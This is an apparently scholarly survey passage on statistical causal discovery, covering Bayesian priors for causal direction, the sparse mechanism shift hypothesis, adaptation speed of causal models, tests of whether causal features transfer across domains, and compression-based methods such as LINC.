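The estimated probability of error assumes that nature draws mechanisms from the model's prior. If it doesn't, let Q stand for the true distributions over datasets and Q(E) for the true probability of error. Dhir and colleagues prove that

$$2\,|Q(E)-P(E)|\le \mathrm{TV}[Q_{X\to Y},P_{X\to Y}]+\mathrm{TV}[Q_{Y\to X},P_{Y\to X}]$$

If both distances are 0.1, the true error rate lies within ten percentage points of the estimate, but if both are close to 1, the bound is uninformative. The distances compare distributions over whole datasets, so when the true mechanisms lie outside the model, even a slight mismatch becomes easy to detect in a large enough sample, and the distance approaches 1. The bound is therefore most useful when the model contains the true mechanisms and the prior only weights them somewhat differently.

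Plausible priors can favour the wrong causal direction, even in a randomized trial. In an invented example, a coin toss assigns half of 1,000 patients to a drug and half to a placebo, and 90% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Because treatment was randomized, the causal direction must run from treatment to recovery. But treatment is split evenly while 80% of patients recover overall, so uniform priors favour recovery as the cause by about 1.6 to 1. A trial with a million patients and the same proportions would give about the same odds. Uniform priors would make this mistake for nearly every trial with equal groups, because they treat all splits of the cause as equally likely when the experimenters have deliberately chosen an even one.

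### More than two variables

Three variables have only 25 possible causal graphs, few enough to calculate a marginal likelihood for each. Dhir, Sedgwick and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery*, did this for 30 datasets drawn from their own model and report very few errors. For larger problems, with too many graphs to check, they give each variable a Gaussian process that takes all the other variables as inputs, with an adjustable weight on each. A weight near zero means there is no arrow from that input. A gradient method then maximizes a lower bound on the marginal likelihood while penalizing causal loops.

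This shortcut made more errors than checking every graph when there were three variables. It still did better than its competitors on 50-variable data generated by random neural networks and on simulated gene networks with 20 genes. One competitor, SDCD, uses the same penalty for loops but fits a neural network by ordinary likelihood. SDCD's lower scores are some evidence for the Bayesian comparison, though the two methods also differ in the functions they fit.

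Results on real data are mixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Dhir and colleagues tested their method on 853 measurements of 11 proteins whose accepted causal graph has 18 arrows. The method proposed 15 arrows and had an F1 score of 0.48, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. This score implies that about eight of the 15 were right. The next best method scored 0.36. But their method tied for last on a measure that counts wrong predictions about interventions, with 59 errors among 110 ordered pairs of proteins.

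Computation limits this line of work. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that models simple enough for an exact marginal likelihood may not suit the data, and that the calculation is difficult for neural networks. *SVI-DAG* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each arrow with a number between 0 and 1 so that gradient methods apply, but during the search the graph may contain loops, which a causal graph can't have.

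### Evidence about causation or about the prior

Liang and colleagues hold that the causal direction between two variables cannot be identified without constraints on the mechanisms. Without such constraints, the shortest description depends on the choice of code, and a prior is a code in this sense. Dhir and colleagues agree that the choice of prior is subjective, but argue that every method for finding causal direction relies on assumptions that may be false, and that a prior is a softer assumption than a rule excluding most distributions.

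We can use the randomized trial to check how much the independence of mechanisms contributes to identifying the causal direction. We keep the uniform priors on the two conditional probabilities and vary only the prior on x, the probability of the cause. In large samples, the odds are as follows.

| Prior density for the cause | Odds that treatment causes recovery |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.64 to 1 |
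| Proportional to $x(1-x)$ | 1 to 1 |
| Proportional to $x^2(1-x)^2$ | 1.56 to 1 |

All three priors are separable and treat the two directions alike, so the independence of mechanisms is compatible with favoring either direction or neither. The answer depends on an additional assumption about which distributions causes tend to have. For full binary tables, I would attribute the result to the prior.

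For numerical data, the extra assumption has more content because it is a claim about nature that could be false. The assumption is that effects are usually smooth functions of their causes and some noise, while causes need not be smooth functions of their effects. A single dataset can't test this, but a collection of cause-effect pairs with known directions can.

Most of the collections in the comparison are weak tests of the assumption, because their simulators compute the effect from the cause with a polynomial, a neural network or a random smooth function. High scores on them mainly show that the approximation works when the assumption is roughly true. The Tübingen pairs are real data, so they do test the assumption, and the AUC of 78.3 is well above guessing. But comparing the variables' separate distributions already gives 75.7, and the conditionals alone do worse than guessing. Most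 of the success on real data therefore comes from how causes are distributed on their own. That pattern may hold for causes in general, or only for the variables that researchers happened to collect.

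## The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

With a single dataset, the choice between X → Y and Y → X depends on assumptions about functions, codes or priors. With datasets from several environments, we can instead assume something about how the environments differ. Schölkopf and colleagues propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only some factors of the causal factorization. More factors usually change if the factorization follows the wrong graph, as in the example of the two countries with different settlement patterns.

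The words "small", "tend" and "usually" make the hypothesis vague. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses a precise version, in which each environment changes at least one mechanism but not all of them. With ten variables, this allows nine mechanisms to change, so it is a weak sense of "sparse".

Researchers also build the hypothesis into statistical models. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies such a model to social surveys. The model gives each mechanism its own probability of changing in a new environment, with a prior that favours small probabilities.

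### Independent mechanisms can all change at once

Schölkopf and colleagues introduce the hypothesis as a consequence of the independence of mechanisms, but when they state it formally they claim only that it is consistent with independence. The weaker claim is right, because independence doesn't limit how often mechanisms change.

Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each changes independently with the same probability when we move to a new environment. If that probability is 10%, one mechanism changes on average. If it is 99%, all ten change in about 90% of new environments. The mechanisms are equally independent in both cases, so independence doesn't guarantee sparse changes. Sparse changes don't require independence either. A single law might govern two mechanisms out of a hundred, and amending it would change both while leaving the other 98 the same.

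The hypothesis therefore needs its own justification. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue that agents in the real world can usually change only one or a few high-level variables at a time. This is a plausible reason to expect sparse changes when a doctor alters one prescription, but less so when comparing two countries that have developed separately for centuries. If each action changes one of 100 mechanisms at random, only about five on average remain untouched after 300 actions, so the hypothesis must be restricted to small changes.

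### The count depends on the variables

Suppose someone switches off a lamp. If the variables are the lamp, the objects in the room and the position of the camera, only the lamp's distribution changes. If we instead use the million pixels of a photograph as variables, and factorize their distribution by conditioning each pixel on the earlier ones, thousands of factors may change. Whether an event causes a sparse change can therefore depend on how we describe it.

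Bengio and colleagues claim that changes are small only in the right representation, and they treat finding it as part of the learning problem. In their experiments, an encoder turned raw observations into new variables, and the correct encoder scored better on an objective that rewards fast adaptation to changed distributions.

Perry and colleagues imagine a scale of causal models. At one end are the microscopic laws of physics, which never change. At the other are models with a few coarse variables and many unmeasured causes, in which every mechanism changes from one environment to the next. They expect detectable changes to be sparse somewhere in between.

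Adding a variable can also make any change sparse. If "country" is a variable that directly affects all the others, then moving from Austria to Ecuador changes only one factor, $P(\text{country})$. But every other mechanism now needs a specification for each country, so the complete description is no shorter. Sparsity is therefore informative only if the remaining mechanisms don't contain a separate entry for each environment.

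### The Mechanism Shift Score

Perry and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a method for choosing a causal graph. For a graph G, they go through every pair of environments and count how many of the graph's conditional distributions differ between the two:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\;\sum_{e<e'}\mathbb{1}\big[P^{e}(X_j\mid PA_j^G)\neq P^{e'}(X_j\mid PA_j^G)\big]$$

Here d is the number of variables, e and e′ are environments, $PA_j^G$ are the direct causes of $X_j$ according to G, and the bracket equals 1 if the distributions differ and 0 if they don't. The method starts from a Markov equivalence class and selects the graph with the lowest Mechanism Shift Score.

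We can extend the cities example with a third country that has the same settlement pattern as country 1 but a colder climate.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities at 1,000 m | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Cold cities among those at 1,000 m | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Cold cities among those at 200 m | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Cold cities overall | 32% | 50% | 42% |
| Cities at 1,000 m among the cold ones | 50% | 80% | 43% |
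| Cities at 1,000 m among the warm ones | 6% | 20% | 3% |

For A → T, $P(A)$ differs in two of the three pairs of countries, and so does $P(T|A)$, which gives a score of 4. For T → A, both factors differ in all three pairs, which gives 6. The method therefore picks A → T. If we had only checked whether each factor is the same in all three countries, the graphs would have tied, because no factor in either direction is. Comparing the countries in pairs breaks the tie because countries 1 and 2 share a climate and countries 1 and 3 share a settlement pattern.

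The true graph never has a higher score than another graph. If the mechanism for $X_j$ changes, the distribution of $X_j$ conditional on any other set of variables also changes, except in exact coincidences. For example, if 40% of the low cities in country 3 were cold instead of 30%, half of its cities would be cold overall, as in country 2, and the score for T → A would fall to 5. Perry and colleagues exclude these coincidences by assuming faithfulness.

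Ties are more of a problem, because they occur whenever every pair of environments differs in all mechanisms or in none. Perry and colleagues calculate how many environments make a tie unlikely. In the simple case where each mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments, their bound for n environments and M candidate graphs is

$$\Pr[\text{the true graph alone has the lowest score}]\ge 1-M\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

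The product $\rho(1-\rho)$ is the probability that one mechanism changes while a neighbouring one stays the same, which reveals the direction of an arrow. The exponent is the number of separate pairs that n environments can form. With two candidate graphs and ρ = 50%, 26 environments guarantee a unique answer with 95% probability. With ρ = 10% or ρ = 90%, it takes 80. Rare changes therefore have no advantage over frequent ones in this theorem, which requires a mixture of changed and unchanged mechanisms and works best when half of them change.

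Perry and colleagues simulated random graphs with six variables, at first using a perfect test for whether two distributions differ. As they added environments, their method recovered the whole graph, while a standard method that pools all the environments learned nothing beyond the equivalence class. Recovery took more environments when changes were very rare or very frequent, as the bound predicts.

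They then replaced the perfect test with real statistical tests on three environments of 500 observations each. A test that assumes linear relations did noticeably worse than more flexible ones, because the simulated relations were nonlinear. But an older method that counts changes in the parameters of a linear model did surprisingly well.

Perry and colleagues tested the method on a real dataset of 11 proteins in nine experimental settings. Exactly one graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows point the same way as in the accepted graph. They report that biologists suspect the remaining connections belong to feedback loops, or disagree about their direction. However, the method started from the equivalence class of the accepted graph, so the positions of the arrows were given and it only had to orient them. The settings were also laboratory experiments, so the success is weak evidence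 about how often natural changes are sparse.

With real data, the number of mechanisms that count as changed also depends on the sample size. The relation between altitude and temperature surely differs between Austria and Switzerland, and with enough weather stations a test would detect the difference. Every mechanism would then count as changed, whichever graph we used. With less data, the test detects only the large changes, and Perry and colleagues note that this is why their method can do better with an imperfect test than with a perfect one. They also concede that sparsity is hard to verify, and that the method requires any hidden common causes to stay fixed within each environment.

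### Whether causal models adapt faster

If only a few mechanisms change, a model that stores the mechanisms separately needs only a few updates. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes this as one of the main arguments that causal models are efficient. Bengio and colleagues used this idea to infer the causal direction. They fitted a model of $P(X)P(Y|X)$ and a model of $P(Y)P(X|Y)$ to the same distribution, changed one mechanism, and let both models learn from a few new observations. The model with the true direction often adapted faster, so they proposed using adaptation speed as a signal of the causal direction.

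Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that having fewer parameters to update doesn't by itself make learning faster. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each observation, usually don't depend on the number of parameters. After T observations, the expected error (the average number of extra units of code length per observation) is at most

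$$\frac{\delta/c+cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

where c sets the size of the steps and B limits the size of the gradients. The same c and B can serve both models. What differs is δ, the squared distance between the parameters before the change and the best parameters after it.

For variables with K possible values, the parameters are scores, and raising a value's score by 1 multiplies its odds against each other value by about 2.7. When a change affects only the distribution of the cause, Le Priol and colleagues prove that δ is at least K times as large for the anticausal model as for the causal model. For example, from country 1 to country 2, the odds that a city is high rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, which gives δ = 0.96 for the causal model. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being high also rise fourfold among both cold and warm cities, so the anticausal model has to make the same change twice. It also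 has to update the share of cold cities, which brings its δ to 2.21.

Changes to the effect can favour the anticausal model. Suppose people in country 1 build a climate-controlled dome over every city, so that 5% of cities are cold whatever their altitude. This changes only $P(T|A)$ in the causal factorization but both factors in the anticausal one. Even so, the causal model's δ is 10.6, because the probability of cold falls a great deal for high cities and considerably for low ones. One large change to $P(T)$ and two moderate ones to $P(A|T)$ give the anticausal model a δ of 4.3. In this example, the causal model has the smaller δ only if the domes leave between about 42% and 86% of cities cold.

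Le Priol and colleagues tested the theory with 100 random pairs of distributions for variables with 20 values. They drew the original mechanisms from independent uniform priors, as Bengio and colleagues had done. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The gap was larger for changes to the cause, so the causal model would still be faster on average if both kinds of change were equally common.

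As the Bayesian comparison of binary variables showed, those uniform priors also make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so the direction can be partly inferred without a change of environment. With a prior that removes this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. For normally distributed variables with ten dimensions, the causal model was slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models were equally fast after changes to the effect.

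Later work also finds that adaptation speed depends on what changes. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as gender, to the two variables. If only the distribution of the attribute changes, the two models adapt equally fast, because both contain that distribution as a separate factor. The causal model adapts faster after other changes, in some cases only under an extra condition. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted slightly faster than other modular models, and that the updates were concentrated in the modules for the changed mechanisms. The number of changed mechanisms therefore predicts adaptation speed poorly, since one large change can require more learning than several small ones.

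### Changes in real tabular data

Early evidence on real changes of environment came from tabular data about people, such as census records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five such datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relation between features and label, $P(Y|X)$, were more common than changes in the distribution of the features, $P(X)$.

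Frequent changes in $P(Y|X)$ in tabular data would be evidence that the mechanism for Y often changes if X contained exactly the direct causes of Y. The mechanism does sometimes change. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household may receive them in one state but not in another. But the features in a census table include effects of the label and leave out many of its causes, so $P(Y|X)$ can change while the mechanism for Y stays the same. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of such changes in tables to missing variables and hidden common causes. In computer vision, by contrast, people label similar images consistently, so most changes are in $P(X)$.

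Reddy and colleagues show that a change in one hidden common cause can alter every observable distribution. In the earlier example of a drug that women take more often than men, half of the patients were women. If we raise that share to 80% and change nothing else, the following changes appear in a dataset that omits gender.

| | Half are women | 80% are women |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 50% | 68% |
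| Recover, among those who take it | 74% | 78% |
| Recover, among those who don't | 46% | 55% |
| Recover overall | 60% | 71% |
| Took the drug, among those who recover | 62% | 75% |
| Took the drug, among those who don't | 33% | 51% |

Only one mechanism has changed, but both factors differ whichever way we factorize the two remaining variables, so the Mechanism Shift Score would be 2 for either direction. The finding that $P(Y|X)$ often changes is thus compatible with sparse changes in a complete causal graph, but it doesn't support them. It does show that sparsity often fails for the variables people have recorded, which are the ones a learner has to work with.

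### Whether causal features transfer better

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a practical consequence of stable mechanisms. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as regions or groups of people. For each task, they used published research to select "causal" features, those that almost certainly affect the label and that the label almost certainly doesn't affect. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those for which the direction of causation was uncertain or ran both ways.

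The dataset for predicting whether someone has a diabetes diagnosis has 25 features. The four causal ones are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are among the six features that Nastl and Hardt regard as effects of diabetes.

They trained 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, models with all the features were the most accurate both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with the causal features came last. Models with all the features also tended to lose less accuracy when moved to a new domain. Models with the causal features lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone. They often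 did essentially that in seven of the 16 tasks.

In all five tasks with features that were effects of the label, adding those features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new domains. Used alone, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess, and in two of the tasks they did very badly in new domains. Methods designed to find invariant relations, including invariant risk minimization, did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causal graphs rarely identified any direct causes of the label.

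Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features. To check, they trained another 468,000 models, dropping or adding single features and trying 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy in new domains. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions don't support the case for causal features.

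Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a predictor based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the features may change arbitrarily and the mechanism for the label stays fixed. After a moderate change, another predictor may have a smaller error. In the coloured digits, for example, shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, but colour is the better predictor wherever it disagrees with the label less than 25% of the time.

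Another possible explanation, from Nastl and Hardt, is that the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If those proportions depend only on the features, the best predictor that uses all features in one domain is also the best in the others.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, for the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. The relation changed the most for many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, and hardly changed for many of the others. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged which features are causes or omitted common causes, so the experiment didn't test predictors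 based on stable mechanisms. The criticism is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to find a stable mechanism in such data, even with expert knowledge.

Their own simulation generates the label from a stable feature x and a group of other features r:

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

The training data had s = 1. A linear model with all features was more accurate when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and a model with x alone was more accurate when s became −1. If r has mean zero and is unrelated to x, using r adds error proportional to $(1-s)^2$, and ignoring it adds error proportional to $s^2$. Ignoring r therefore gives lower error only if s in the test data is below 1/2, half its training value. The formula also uses r to produce y, which would make r a cause whose mechanism has changed, so the simulation is evidence more about whether features are stable than about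 whether they are causal.

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden common causes whose distribution varies between domains. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label can carry information about the hidden cause, as a patient's height would in the drug example if gender were left out. Adding such a feature makes the relation between features and label more stable. Reddy and colleagues report the following accuracies on the same three sets of features for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

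| | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, training domains | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost, new domains | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, new domains | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

The small causal set clearly does worst, but the arguably causal set does nearly as well as all the features, and slightly better than them with the neural network. Part of Nastl and Hardt's result may therefore come from how few features they were willing to call causal. For predicting death in hospital, for example, they chose five out of 7,491.

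*CAFE* (2026) uses causal knowledge more loosely. Its method uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features, but does not exclude non-causal features outright. When its models were tested on census data from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014, they kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance. A competing method that ignores causes did worse than the raw features in two of these three tests. These results support using causal structure to guide feature construction, but not to discard every non-causal feature.

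*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) directly compares both uses of causal knowledge. It proves that a model using only causal variables has the best worst-case performance, and reports that such a model, trained on patients aged 75 or younger, predicted outcomes accurately for older patients. But a version that also used the non-causal variables was even more accurate.

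## Compressing data from several environments

A code for data from several environments can store a shared mechanism once, but it has to store a changing one again for each environment. Any factorization that keeps some factors fixed across environments therefore saves bits. If few mechanisms change between environments, the causal factorization should usually save the most.

### Counting parameters in the coloured digits

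If the shape S, label Y and colour C of the coloured digits are binary variables with unrestricted probability tables, only $P(C|Y)$ changes between environments. For the causal chain S → Y → C, the code stores one number for $P(S)$ and two for $P(Y|S)$ just once, plus two numbers for $P(C|Y)$ in each environment. For the reversed chain C → Y → S, it stores only the two numbers for $P(S|Y)$ once, and needs three new numbers in each environment, one for $P(C)$ and two for $P(Y|C)$.

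| Description | Numbers needed | 1 environment | 2 environments | 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → Y → C | 3 + 2I | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| C → Y → S | 2 + 3I | 5 | 8 | 32 |
| S ← Y → C | 3 + 2I | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| A complete table per environment | 7I | 7 | 14 | 70 |

The reversed chain does worse because a change in one causal factor changes both reverse factors, as with altitude and temperature, except in exact coincidences. The coloured digits are one such coincidence when the shapes are equally common, because $P(C)$ then never changes and the reversed chain also takes 3 + 2I numbers. It takes more when the shapes are not equally common. For example, if 20% of the images show a high digit, 35% have label 1, and the colour that goes with label 1 appears on 41% of the images in the first training environment, 38% in the second and 62% in the test environment.

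At the usual $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, the parameters for ten environments of 1,000 images take about 120 bits for the causal chain and 163 for the reversed one. The 43-bit gap is strong evidence, but the values of S, Y and C take roughly 20,000 bits, so a code that wasted 1% more on the data in one direction than in the other would hide the gap.

The graph S ← Y → C, in which the label causes both the shape and the colour, takes as many numbers as the causal chain for any number of environments. A shift in colour therefore shows the direction of the arrow between Y and C but not of the one between S and Y. The environments would also have to differ in their mix of digits to show the direction between S and Y. If $P(S)$ changed in every environment too, the causal chain would take 2 + 3I numbers and each of the other two graphs 5I, which is 32 against 50 for ten environments.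 While the mix of digits stays fixed, a classifier doesn't need to know this direction, because $P(Y|S)$ is the same in every environment under both graphs.

### Grouping environments

A mechanism can also take a few forms that recur across environments. In the three-country example, countries 1 and 2 shared a climate, and countries 1 and 3 shared a settlement pattern. The causal factorization needs two versions of $P(A)$ with one number each and two versions of $P(T|A)$ with two numbers each, or six numbers in total. The reverse factorization needs three versions of each factor, or nine numbers. The code must also specify which countries share a version of each factor. There are five ways to divide three countries into groups, so specifying the grouping takes about 2.3 bits per factor in either direction.

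Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2022), in *Discovering Invariant and Changing Mechanisms from Data*, built a method on this idea called Vario. It identifies variables as causes of Y if the functions that predict Y from them have short descriptions in all environments. Vario uses functions with a fixed set of parameters. Its successor LINC, from Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023), in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*, uses Gaussian processes and so allows almost any smooth function. LINC rests on a version of the postulate of independent mechanisms for several environments:

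$$K(P(X))\stackrel{+}{=}\sum_{i}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_i}K(P(X_i\mid pa_i,\pi))$$

Here $\Pi_i$ divides the environments into groups that share the mechanism of $X_i$, and $\pi$ is one of the groups. In place of K, LINC sums three terms for each function: how badly it fits the data, how rough it is, and a penalty that grows with the variety of functions the inputs could distinguish. This sum is close to the negative logarithm of a Gaussian process's marginal likelihood, so it is the same kind of score Dhir and colleagues use for a single dataset. LINC searches for the graph and groups with the smallest total. The score has no separate term for stating the groups, which would take about 17 bits per variable for ten environments.

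In one illustration, X causes Y through a mechanism that is the same in four environments and different in the fifth. LINC's code is shortest when it uses one function for Y given X in those four environments and another in the fifth. This is still true if the distribution of X changes in all five environments, but predicting X from Y would then take a separate function for each environment. Counting unchanged mechanisms would also find the causal direction here, but LINC doesn't require any mechanism to stay the same in most environments.

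Mameche and colleagues prove that, if the true functions belong to the class they consider and no common cause is hidden, the shortest description recovers the right groups and the right Markov equivalence class. To get the direction of every arrow, they also assume that the groups for one variable are statistically independent of the groups for any other. The shortest description then gives the correct directions as the number of environments grows without limit. For a finite number, their guarantee requires at least $-2p^{-2}\log p$ environments, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest version of any mechanism. This is about six environments if $p$ is one half and about 460 if $p$ is one in ten.

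The assumption of independent changes is separate from the postulate. Two mechanisms could share no information and still change in the same environments, for example if the hospitals that buy new scanners also adopt new treatment rules. Each factor would then have two versions in either direction, so with binary variables both factorizations would take six numbers.

### How well LINC does

In simulations with six variables and five environments of 500 observations, two mechanisms changed in each environment. LINC, the Mechanism Shift Score and an older method that counts changes in linear models each started from the correct equivalence class and had to orient the arrows. All three found every direction once there were enough environments, but LINC needed fewer than the other two. On simulated gene expression data, in which each environment switched off one gene, LINC did best, especially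 with few environments, and the Mechanism Shift Score did poorly.

LINC also oriented arrows when there was only one environment and so no mechanisms to share. Mameche and colleagues attribute this to additive noise, since their code describes each variable as a smooth function of its causes plus independent noise. The simulator for the six-variable graphs generates data in that form. These simulations therefore can't show how much of LINC's success comes from reusing mechanisms and how much from the additive-noise assumption, which already works on a single dataset.

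On the real protein data that Perry and colleagues had used, LINC got 14 of 17 arrows right, against 12 for the Mechanism Shift Score. The reported F1 scores, 0.90 and 0.83, seem to be calculated by counting a reversed arrow as wrong but not also as missing, so the percentages of correct arrows, 82% and 71%, are easier to interpret. A difference of two arrows on one dataset is weak evidence that LINC is better. Both methods again started from the equivalence class of the accepted graph.

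Liang and colleagues object to claims that scores of this kind identify the true graph. They argue that a graph is identifiable only if no other graph in the model class can fit the data equally well, and in that case cross-entropy alone would find it. The objection is consistent with LINC's results with one environment but less so with the coloured digits, where all three graphs can represent the data exactly and only model length distinguishes them.

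Hidden common causes can remove the saving, and LINC assumes there are none. In the drug example, leaving out gender made both factors change with the share of women, whichever causal direction was used, so either order takes 3I numbers for I environments. A description that includes gender as an unobserved variable takes one number per environment for the share of women, plus six fixed numbers for the mechanisms of treatment and recovery. For ten environments, that is 16 numbers instead of 30. A code that allows hidden variables could therefore detect this one from data on the drug and recovery alone.

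Osman Mian, Michael Kamp and Jilles Vreeken published a related method in 2023 for finding causal graphs and detecting interventions across environments. Liang and colleagues list it among the papers that replace K with description length. The newest of these methods, *SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025), handles time series from several locations. It groups both locations and stretches of time, so a winter mechanism can recur every year. Starting from an empty graph, it repeatedly looks for times when mechanisms change, regroups the data, and adds the arrows that save the most bits, until nothing changes.

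Mameche and colleagues prove that with enough locations and long enough series, the true model has the shortest description. The result requires that all locations change at the same moments and that each period between changes lasts a minimum time. They applied the method to river flow and to exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, and the patterns it found match earlier research. Causal direction is easier to determine in time series because an arrow from yesterday's value to today's can only point one way. Code length is needed only to orient the arrows between variables at the same moment.

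### Algorithmic causality

LINC and related methods assume that there is a true graph to recover. Liang and colleagues propose a weaker definition of causation for cases where the data can't determine the graph. Under their definition, X algorithmically causes Y if the program that a compressor selects as the shortest description of the data contains a subprogram of the form "if X = … then Y = …" and none in the opposite direction.

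Algorithmic causality is thus a property of the selected program, not of the distribution. Two compressors can give different causal accounts of the same data without either being wrong, and Liang and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth to recover. The framework treats the environment as another variable that nobody has to mark as special. This suits data such as text, where no label shows which words set the context for the others.

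The programs considered here work in three steps. First, the program creates mechanisms that don't yet belong to any variable, such as "something falls at 9.8 m/s²". It then attaches them to particular variables, such as an apple in Europe or an iron ball in Asia. Finally, it multiplies the probabilities from all the mechanisms that apply to a given observation. Gravity differs slightly between Europe and Asia, but the program stores two values only if the second saves more bits on the data than it takes to store.

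A search over all programs is impossible. Liang and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide which programs halt on every input of a given length and produce a usable code, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. They therefore fix a machine V that accepts programs only from a checkable list. The list still has to be able to express every distribution at a given precision, so the restriction applies to how a program is written and not to which distributions are possible. The finite codebook complexity of the data is then

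$$C_V(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\min_{T,p}\{\,2\,l_V(T)+1+l(p)\;:\;T(p)=x_1,\dots,x_n\,\}$$

where $l_V(T)$ is the length of the program's index on the list and $l(p)$ is the length of the encoded data. This is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. The index counts twice because the code has to show where it ends, and does so by first writing as many 1s as the index has digits. That is wasteful. An index of 40 bits costs 81 bits here, but a little over 50 if one writes its length in binary first. The doubled charge favours simpler models more than necessary.

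### Two propositions about coding length

Liang and colleagues then show that programs with separate, reusable mechanisms are shorter on certain machines. Proposition 22 concerns a machine that stores every factor as a full table. In its setting, one variable's mechanism changes between environments and doesn't depend on every other variable, while the joint distribution of the other variables stays fixed. If the variables have many possible values, storing the factors separately takes far fewer bits than storing the whole joint distribution.

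For three variables with 16 values each, eight environments, and probabilities accurate to 10 bits, the joint table takes about 328,000 bits and the separate factors about 55,000. The factors need 24 bits per entry because multiplying rounded numbers loses accuracy. With binary variables, this extra precision adds more bits than factoring saves, and the factors take 1,056 bits against 640 for the joint table. The proposition also states that the factors' length relative to the joint table approaches zero as the number of variables grows. By the count in its proof, this is wrong if the number of values per variable stays fixed. In the example with 16 values, the factors stay at about a sixth of the joint table's length if the changing variable depends on all but one of the others.

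The proposition compares a factorized code with an unfactorized one. It does not compare causal directions, and a reversed factorization can also be much shorter than the joint table. In the coloured digits example, the reversed chain took 32 numbers for ten environments, while the complete tables took 70.

Proposition 23 is about reuse. Suppose the sender and receiver share a library of M mechanisms, and the program has N places to fill, such as one for each environment. It could name a mechanism for each place, which takes $N\log_2 M$ bits. Or it could first name the k different mechanisms it will use and then assign them to the places, which takes

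$$\log_2 k+\log_2\binom{M}{k}+\log_2\big(k!\,S(N,k)\big)$$

bits, where $S(N,k)$ is the number of ways to divide N places into k groups. The proposition states that the second method is shorter when k is small compared with N and less than half of M, and that its advantage shrinks as k grows. With ten environments and a library of 18 mechanisms, naming one for each environment takes 42 bits. The second method takes 18 bits for two different mechanisms, 33 for four and 43 for seven, so with seven it no longer helps.

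Causal direction doesn't appear in this result either, so it is evidence about direction only when combined with the finding of Perry and colleagues that a change in one causal factor changes both reverse factors. The reverse factorization then tends to need more distinct mechanisms, and Proposition 23 quantifies how much they add to the description length. The library, which the machine's designer chooses, has to contain suitable mechanisms for both directions.

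### Two simulations

Liang and colleagues' first experiment has ten environments with only ten observations each. X is a count whose average differs between environments, and Y is X plus normally distributed noise in all of them. In three versions, the ten environments share two, four or seven different averages. The program is told that X causes Y and is given the mechanism for Y, so it only has to choose how many averages to use from a library of 18.

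When Liang and colleagues minimized only the bits for the data, they usually selected the true number of mechanisms and sometimes a larger one. Adding the bits for the model gave simpler models. The version with seven averages, which include 12 and 14, shows why. Using 13 for both of those environments adds only about 1.1 bits for their 20 combined observations, while going from seven mechanisms to six saves about 1.9 bits, or 3.8 with the doubled penalty. With 100 observations per environment, the merger would add about 11 bits, more than it saves. In the experiment, too, the selected number of mechanisms rose as the environments got more data.

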